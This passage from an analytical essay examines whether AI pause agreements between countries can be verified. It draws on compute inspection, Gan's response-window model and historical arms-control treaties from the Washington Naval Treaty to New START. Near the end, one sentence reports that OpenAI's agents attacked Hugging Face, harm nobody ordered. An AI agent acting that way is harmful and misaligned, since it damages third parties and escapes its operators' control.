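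Inspectors could instead visit every data centre that might be large enough. According to a 2023 estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Checking the smaller ones too would multiply the number of visits by 8 to 90. Going from two parties to eight under a common inspectorate only multiplies the number of inspections by four, so falling compute needs are probably a more serious problem than the growing number of parties.

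Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a training run needs. If only the leader had them, inspectors could concentrate on the leader, but diffusion makes them available to anyone with a thousand hidden chips. Hidden chips also become more useful without anyone buying more, since three years from now 1,100 of them could do what takes 29,000 today.

### Checks that don't rest on chips

An agreement could slow this down by limiting research into better algorithms. If efficiency improved only 1.2-fold a year instead of threefold, it would take almost six years before the example run could be done with fewer than 10,000 chips.

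But research is hard to monitor through hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, though, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas.

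Scher lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research, and many involve watching people and organisations. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could interview researchers or use AI to review a company's code.

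Inspectors would also check training runs on monitored chips for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use the algorithm on a large monitored cluster without revealing itself.

The cost of these checks depends on how many people must be watched. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could matter for frontier AI, and new entrants would probably increase that number. But larger projects are harder to keep secret. If each person involved has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance that someone reports it within a year is 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of 20.

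This advantage disappears if AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project then needs only chips. The spread of one such system could therefore weaken verification more than the spread of many training methods.

### Catching a breakout in time

The hopeful reply is that verification only has to catch a breakout before it matters, not catch every violation. If rivals could easily recover from a secret six-month sprint, discovering it after a year might be soon enough.

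Verification costs much less when inspections can be less frequent. Suppose a breakout becomes dangerous after *w* months, so inspectors have to visit each party once in every *w* months. With *n* parties, they make 12*n*/*w* visits a year. Two parties that need a visit every three months require 8 visits a year, and so do eight parties that need one every twelve months. So if diffusion increases the number of developers from two to eight, but breakouts also take four times as long to become dangerous, the number of visits stays the same.

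American officials used a similar standard in the Cold War. *SALT II*, a paper on the CIA's website about verifying limits on Soviet nuclear weapons, calls verification adequate if it makes the chance of timely discovery "high enough to deter a significant violation". Discovery had to come early enough for the United States to protect itself. A few hidden missiles might not have changed the balance between two huge arsenals, so the Americans could tolerate some uncertainty about the count.

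The standard was controversial because people disagreed about which violations were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argues that Soviet violations often mattered militarily and that verification had failed to deter them, with the SS-25 missile as a leading example. The same disagreement would arise over AI. Arbel and Tokson would presumably worry less about a secret six-month lead than Anthropic would.

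The reply is also weaker for AI in two ways. Rivals can't distil a model they don't know exists, so they may need longer than the measured lags to catch up after a secret advance. The Cold War standard is also about one side gaining an advantage, which makes it less suited to an agreement meant to prevent accidents, since a secret training run could cause a disaster even if it would never have produced a lasting lead.

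### A response window that shrinks

Fudenberg and Koh found that firms able to hide new capabilities can sustain pacing at intermediate risk only if rivals detect cheating quickly enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies the same problem between two countries and adds the cost of monitoring.

The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy as the follower gets closer, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research closes *a* of the gap *G* each month and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time is then

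ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

Under the agreement, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower reaches the leader's frozen level. The time it has to do this, the response window, is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

In Gan's illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out and gets away with it gets 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6.

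If a country cheats, monitoring discovers it at an average rate of *m* times a month, at a cost to each country of 27*m*. A cheater escapes discovery during a window of *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both end up with 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

e^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

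At the start of the pause, the window is twelve months, and fairly weak monitoring is enough to deter cheating. A 32% chance of discovery in time does that, because a cheater that gets caught loses so much. A government might still be uncomfortable, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's example. A country that breaks out later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

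| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost, each | Gain from agreement, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 18.9, the window falls below the critical 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost both countries more than the agreement is worth to them.

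Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8 of a planned 36. The agreement lasts only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

The clock runs because computing power grows, so an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would stop the clock. Secret improvements to algorithms would speed it up, because they help a cheater in the same way as extra chips.

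In Gan's two-country model, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. Adding a third country might have the same effect, because each country would have to pay to monitor two rivals instead of one, unless the gain from agreement also rose.

Being overtaken during the pause may not be the serious loss that the model assumes. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the follower's research is so slow that the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule. The follower therefore gains nothing from breaking out if only the final result matters.

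The threat to restart is also not always believable. Gan's payoffs imply a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race, but the chance is 80% in the takeoff scenario behind the model. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join the race, so the threat becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less dangerous. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

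### Countries that are closer together

Gan's results mostly support the objection that catch-up makes agreements harder to verify. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. Slowing diffusion has the opposite effect. Halving the rate at which the original follower absorbs the leader's methods lengthens its catch-up time to 14.9 months.

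If two countries are equally capable when they agree to pause, one that secretly keeps advancing is ahead at once. If any lead is decisive, its rival has no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring is enough. But the cheater may need a lead of a certain length before it can do anything decisive. In that case, its rival has that long to respond if the cheating begins at the start of the pause.

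| Lead needed to be decisive | How long the agreement works |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | Until month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Until month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Until month 22.8 |

Verification therefore depends on premise 1. Someone who thinks a six-month lead could be decisive should expect an agreement between equals to be impossible at this monitoring cost, while someone who thinks it would take an eighteen-month lead should expect the agreement to work for almost two years. Halving the monitoring cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could start even if a six-month lead were decisive.

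Diffusion may also reduce the value of strategic control, which Gan holds fixed in these comparisons at 4, on a scale where surviving without control is worth 1. Lowering that value to 3 in the same formulas shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 4.6 months. The agreement between leader and follower then lasts until about month 30 instead of month 19. Equally matched parties who think a six-month lead is decisive could keep an agreement for about five months, whereas with a value of 4 they couldn't have one at all. This supports the hopeful reply, because the agreement lasts longer even though monitoring is no cheaper.

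If the prize shrinks further, the effect at first reverses. When control is worth between 2 and about 2.7, a country still gains by cheating, but a country that discovers a breakout would rather stay paused than join a dangerous race for such a small prize. The cheater knows this, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating. When control is worth less than 2, each country prefers to pause whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

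### What inspectors might learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors might learn. They think the budget for inspectors is typically negligible compared with the cost of arming and conflict. This is probably true of AI too, given how much developers spend on chips.

A state has to be transparent enough for its rival to see that it isn't cheating. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the state can't reveal enough to reassure its rival without endangering itself, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

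Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it leaves out the danger that inspectors will pass on damaging information. That danger grows with the number of parties. If each rival's inspectors have an independent 5% chance of passing on something damaging, the risk is 5% for a party with one rival and about 30% for a party with seven.

A smaller prize could help countries avoid the problem, because they might not need inspectors at all. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm in secret, and its rival can detect this only by spying. If the states care almost as much about the future as the present, an agreement without inspections is possible when

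[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that spies notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, *G* is what the cheater gains from being armed rather than punished, and *k* is the cost of attempting to arm secretly.

For example, let *λ* be 0.1, *S* be 10, *G* be 40 and *k* be 0.5. The spies then need a 28% chance of noticing an attempt. If *G* falls to 20, they need only a 6% chance, so satellites and informants might be enough. But if *S* also falls to 5, because a milder arms race leaves less to save, they need a 22% chance. A smaller prize therefore helps a lot only if the agreement remains valuable for some other reason, such as preventing accidents.

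Even satellites can cause disputes. Cold War treaties protected their use for monitoring, but states kept the right to interfere with other kinds of spying. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the boundary between protected monitoring and other spying as very sensitive.

Diffusion might also make inspections more acceptable by leaving fewer secrets to protect. If a rival will have a method within four months anyway, an inspector who leaks it shortens the developer's lead by at most four months. A company that has already published its model's weights has even less to protect.

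However, many secrets don't spread along with AI methods. Inspectors might learn how to sabotage a data centre or what a country's armed forces do with their models. If they copied the weights of an unreleased model, they could give away the leader's entire advantage at once. During a pause, a leaked method could also stay valuable for longer, since neither side is supposed to be developing anything better.

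Automated checks could limit what inspectors see. Scher describes AI systems that would review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten mention methods for proving what happened in a training run without revealing the details. These tools need more work, and the other side would have to be confident that the company had shown the AI reviewer all of its code.

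Without such tools, inspections could themselves spread the leader's capability. If inspectors from the lagging country take the leader's methods home, their country can do more with its own research and depends less on further copying. In Gan's model, a follower that gets 59% of its progress from its own research catches up in 7.6 months, while one that gets 19% takes 12 months, even though both start at the same speed. The agreement works for 2.5 months in the first case and 18.9 months in the second. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the follower could leave the leader too little time to respond to a breakout.

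## What earlier arms agreements show about parity and numbers

We can't tell from recent AI events whether catch-up or entry matters more for cooperation, because Chinese companies have been closing the gap and growing in number at the same time. In the history of arms control, one sometimes happened without the other. The Soviet Union caught up with the United States while no other country was close, and at other times the number of contenders grew, or seemed likely to, while the gaps between them stayed wide.

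| Case | Parties | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | Japan allowed 60% of American battleship tonnage, France and Italy 33% | Limits lasted until the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 2 that mattered | American monopoly | No agreement |
| Missile freeze proposal, 1964 | 2 | United States several times ahead | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 2 leaders and most other states | Five nuclear states, with dozens more able to follow | Agreement, mostly kept |
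| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | 2 | Near parity | Agreement |
| Limits on the United States, Russia and China, since 2020 | 3 | China has about a sixth of the American warheads | No limits so far |

### From an American monopoly to parity

In June 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs and no other country had any. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, with the details of control to come later. Neither side changed its position, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

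The gap made it hard to agree on the order of steps. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and opened its territory to inspectors. Two equal powers could have taken small, matching steps, but that wasn't possible while only one side had the bomb.

The failure had other causes too. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he ran a closed state and would have hated inspectors under any terms. The plan also aimed to eliminate atomic bombs, and a limit of zero is the hardest to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none. Ten hidden bombs would give a cheater a monopoly in a disarmed world, but they would add only 1% to an arsenal of a thousand.

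In 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many missiles, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, and the Soviet Union refused.

By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles built or under construction, and the United States had 1,054. That May the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The limit on defences protected each country's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that could shoot down the few missiles its enemy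 had left after a surprise attack might hope to win a nuclear war.

The Soviet Union led in launchers, while the United States led in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads each, neither of which the freeze covered. Near parity therefore meant that each side led in something. Across the three proposals, the country that was behind refused when the gap was large and signed once it had caught up, as we would expect if catching up makes cooperation easier.

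### Whether parity caused the 1972 agreements

Satellite surveillance, as well as parity, changed between 1964 and 1972. Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze with SALT I and credit satellites, which had become good enough for each side to count the other's missiles without inspectors. This explains well what the agreement covered, since it limited things visible from orbit, but it explains the timing less well. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so the argument has to rest on better coverage, not a new ability. Satellites also don't explain why the Soviet Union would have accepted having the smaller force in 1964, even if both sides could have checked the numbers perfectly.

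The historical work that Coe and Vaynman discuss gives some support to the idea that parity makes agreement easier. Cameron (2018) argues that American beliefs about nuclear superiority affected how willing the United States was to negotiate. Maurer (2018) stresses that the United States favoured limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. By 1972 the United States had stopped adding launchers and the Soviet Union was still adding them, so a freeze stopped only the Soviet Union. Soviet catch-up may have helped because the United States wanted to avoid being overtaken, rather than because either side had lost interest in being ahead.

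Cost is another explanation. Missile defences were expensive and unpopular, and in 1969 the US Senate kept the American programme alive by a single vote. But the effect of cost is hard to separate from the effect of parity. Stafford and Trager observe that one more ship matters less when two rivals have a hundred each than when they have one each, and that a country able to destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it twice. Parity at a very high level made more missiles poor value, whereas a race between two countries with three missiles each might have been fiercer.

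Another possible explanation is détente, the general easing of relations between the two blocs. The talks should have begun in 1968, but the United States put them off after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. In February 1972 Nixon visited China, which gave the Soviet Union a new reason to want good relations with him. The strategist Colin Gray turned this into a general case against arms control, arguing that rivals can agree on limits only when they get on well enough not to need them. On that view, parity had little to do with the agreement. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of work on nuclear history, thinks instead that parity and mutual vulnerability forced the two superpowers to accept and stabilise the status quo in Europe. If he is right, détente was partly a result of Soviet catch-up.

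In the next big negotiation, parity wasn't enough to produce an agreement. Talks on medium-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983 and succeeded in 1987, though neither superpower had gained a decisive advantage in between. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to a narrower inspection plan, which gave inspectors access to one production plant instead of any site at any time. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

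The 1972 agreements did not end the arms race either. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads for more than a decade. Parity seems to have made the Soviet Union willing to sign, and satellites made it possible to check compliance, but the two sides kept competing wherever the terms allowed.

### The treaty against newcomers

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. China became the fifth in 1964. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which other states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Today nine states have them, although about 40 could build them.

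One older theory describes the Nonproliferation Treaty as a cartel that the superpowers forced on everybody else. Another describes it as a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two. In its account, most states were willing to go without the bomb if their neighbours did too, and the superpowers colluded to coerce the few that wanted it anyway. Both parts were necessary, because the superpowers lacked the resources to coerce dozens of states, and the willing states wouldn't have stayed willing if the others had been free to arm.

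The superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting some of its own allies have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that their experience with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. Once armed, France became a difficult member of NATO and China fell out with the Soviet Union. Nuti doubts this. He thinks the Soviet Union cared most about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and that the Americans became keener on stopping proliferation once Soviet missiles could reach them. He cites, among other evidence, a Soviet diplomat's remark that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension.

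On either account, the spread of a technology led rivals to cooperate to stop it from spreading further. In the hopeful argument, by contrast, rivals relax because nobody can keep a lead. The superpowers cooperated because they thought they could still keep most countries out, and they kept racing each other. Under an equivalent agreement on AI, the United States and China would jointly guard model weights and advanced chips against everyone else. This would reduce the number of new entrants without necessarily slowing either country.

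Nuti's account also suggests that catch-up between two leaders can limit entry by others. If Soviet parity made the Americans readier to cooperate, it helped the two superpowers keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Julia Macdonald, in the same set of reviews, asks whether a rising China would share the Soviet interest in collusion. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is already weakening the cooperation that the treaty needs.

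### Buying off a laggard with technology

To get other countries to give up the bomb, the superpowers agreed to share more civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966 they had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other states, several of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The final text therefore promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

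Stafford and Trager modeled bargains in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. When the rewards for coming first are high, a deal may be possible only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a laggard that keeps racing has some chance of getting a weapon, which would be worth 100 to it and lead to a loss of 100 for the leader. The leader can offer civilian technology if the laggard stops racing. The leader would lose 10 by sharing it, and the laggard would gain 25. The leader makes the offer only if the laggard's chance of getting the weapon is above 10%, and the laggard accepts only if its chance is below 25%. A laggard that is catching up can therefore get close enough to a weapon for the leader to offer a deal, and later get too close to accept one.

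Paying the laggard to stop research may work less well than sharing technology with it. If the laggard accepts money and stops, the gap grows until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard expects this and refuses. Sharing technology keeps the gap steady, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. In some versions of the model, sharing works even when the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

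Evidence on the real bargain is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and get them. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Others deny that the bargain was the treaty's purpose. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States didn't commit to helping states that gave up the bomb, and it shared nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty.

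### Five navies

Five great powers agreed to limit their navies in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, so having more parties doesn't make agreement impossible. The United States and Britain each accepted a ceiling of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan accepted 315,000, and France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. They also agreed to build almost no new ships of either type for ten years.

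Japan accepted a smaller share partly because the arms race was ruinous. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's. The powers could also watch each other easily, so the treaty didn't need inspectors and had none. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and Coe and Vaynman quote a French remark that it is difficult to lay a keel "without the world knowing it".

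The conference also had to deal with alliances. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, so the United States might have faced two fleets with a combined share of eight against its own five. A separate treaty signed during the conference replaced that alliance. Without that treaty, the 5:5:3 ratio would have looked much less safe to the United States.

Competition soon moved to cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited in size but not in number. The London treaty of 1930 covered them, but France and Italy did not accept its main limits because Italy wanted equality with France. At the end of 1934 Japan, which wanted equality with the United States and Britain, gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits expired two years later.

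Two of the five parties objected to their rank. Each additional party adds another rank to settle, which supports the objection that new entrants make agreements harder. But Japan's decision had a lot to do with its own politics, since opponents of naval limits had gained power there and the country had invaded Manchuria in 1931. The agreement also lasted fourteen years, which is fairly long for an arms agreement among five rivals. Attempts in the same period to limit armies and air forces failed, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to the difficulty of checking compliance. The parties' ability to observe each other's forces probably mattered more than the number of parties.

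### Three nuclear powers

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without verification. Trump called this a good idea but apparently didn't reply before the deadline.

Parity between Russia and the United States didn't save the treaty. *Три в уме*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, quotes SIPRI figures of about 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States, 620 for China, 290 for France and 225 for Britain.

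The United States wants China included in disarmament talks, but the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian says China won't join at this stage because its forces "are not on the same scale" (Fortune, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that China has long held that the two larger powers have "special and primary responsibilities" to make cuts first. The Soviet Union took a similar position in 1964, when it was far behind the United States and refused to freeze the gap. This suggests that China might sign once its forces are closer in size to those of the other two, though by then it would be a bigger problem for them.

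The number of parties also causes trouble. Russia says that if China is included in an agreement, Britain and France should be too. Both refuse, and Kommersant notes that they give the same reason as China.

A third party changes what parity means. Suppose the United States and Russia each have 1,550 deployed warheads, the former New START limit, and China has 500. If the Americans fear that Russia and China could act together, they face 2,050 warheads and may want to match them. Russia would then want 2,050 too, which would leave the Americans facing 2,550. As long as China has any warheads, the United States can't match Russia and China combined while Russia matches the United States. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that what deters one rival may not deter the other, and that one might attack while the Americans are busy with the other.

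Two companies with similar models can agree to stay level, but if there are three, and two of them might merge or share their work, the third could fall behind even if all of them keep to the agreement. The problem would be worse among three states that use AI for military purposes.

In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the language modest and suggests that the three countries start by agreeing to notify each other before missile launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia. Combining these agreements into one would avoid the question of how many missiles each country may have. The paper also suggests China could accept the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because China is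 unlikely to exceed it.

### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz questioned the assumption behind all these negotiations, that limits are worth having. He argued that more nuclear states "may be better". He reasoned that countries often start wars because they expect to win with tolerable losses. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the possible losses are obvious and enormous, so even a reckless leader becomes careful. A fairly small force is enough to deter an attack if some of it would survive one, so states needn't match each other's numbers. Waltz wanted the spread to be gradual, to give new nuclear states and their neighbours time to adjust.

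Scott Sagan, his opponent in a long-running debate, asked whether the organisations that hold the weapons would behave as their leaders intended. Armed forces have their own routines and interests, and they hide mistakes. Complicated systems also fail in ways nobody foresaw. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the take-off signal, and pilots were heading for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them. Sagan expected new nuclear states, with less money and less secure governments, to have more such accidents.

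No two nuclear states have fought a nuclear war, which fits Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make states peaceful. China kept a small arsenal for decades instead of chasing the superpowers, which fits his view that states don't have to race. The superpowers' own behavior fits these views badly. Macdonald asks why they built such huge arsenals after each could already destroy the other, and why they worked so hard to stop nuclear weapons from spreading if the weapons make states peaceful. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan saw it as a warning, while Waltz thought the fear of nuclear weapons had kept it small.

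Waltz and Sagan were partly describing different risks. The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could make deliberate war between any two of them less likely and still raise the chance of an accident somewhere. Waltz's argument is closest to the hopeful one about AI, because he thought that a rival who can't win has little reason to fight or race. Sagan's is closest to the objections about entry, and its importance grows with the share of AI's dangers that come from accidents.

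### Where the comparison with AI fails

Near parity in missiles was fairly stable because both sides could retaliate, even if one had a few more. AI has no settled equivalent. Nearly matching a rival's AI doesn't give a state any particular power to punish an attacker, although a nuclear state still has its missiles. Stafford and Trager also think that further progress in AI keeps its value for longer than extra warheads do, since better systems bring new abilities and profits. If so, parity wouldn't make more AI research pointless, as it did more missiles in 1972. The race to build the first bomb, which nobody managed to negotiate limits on, may be a closer parallel than the race to add missiles.

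Commercial developers change the incentives too. Governments bought every battleship and missile, so they could stop a race by cancelling orders, but AI companies sell to millions of customers and would lose income in a pause. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to curb a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. In this respect, AI looks more like the aircraft of the 1920s than like battleships. The interwar powers left military aircraft unlimited partly because airliners could become bombers and nobody could say where civil aviation ended.

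However, private ownership could make inspections easier. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a state when civilian firms run the sites and a free press already reports much of what inspectors would see. These conditions fit American AI companies better than missile bases, at least until the companies do more secret military work.

The NPT also relied on a physical bottleneck that model weights lack. A state with a stolen bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, few and slow. Someone with stolen model weights needs only chips, which might serve as the bottleneck for AI, but a small model can run on hardware that is already widespread. A government can also dismantle its bombs, as South Africa did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

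Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly than AI capability has. Only three more countries tested a bomb in the seventeen years between the first Soviet test and the superpowers' agreement on the core of the NPT. AI followers have been catching up in months, so leaders would have much less time to discover a common interest in keeping others out.

Finally, apart from accidents of the kind that worried Sagan, a missile is launched only when someone orders it, and deterrence works by dissuading that person. An AI system could do serious harm that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they attacked Hugging Face, and the threat of retaliation would not prevent it. Reactor safety is a better nuclear precedent for that danger than missile limits are. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with long experience of nuclear energy share what they know with newcomers,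 because an accident in one country can contaminate its neighbours.
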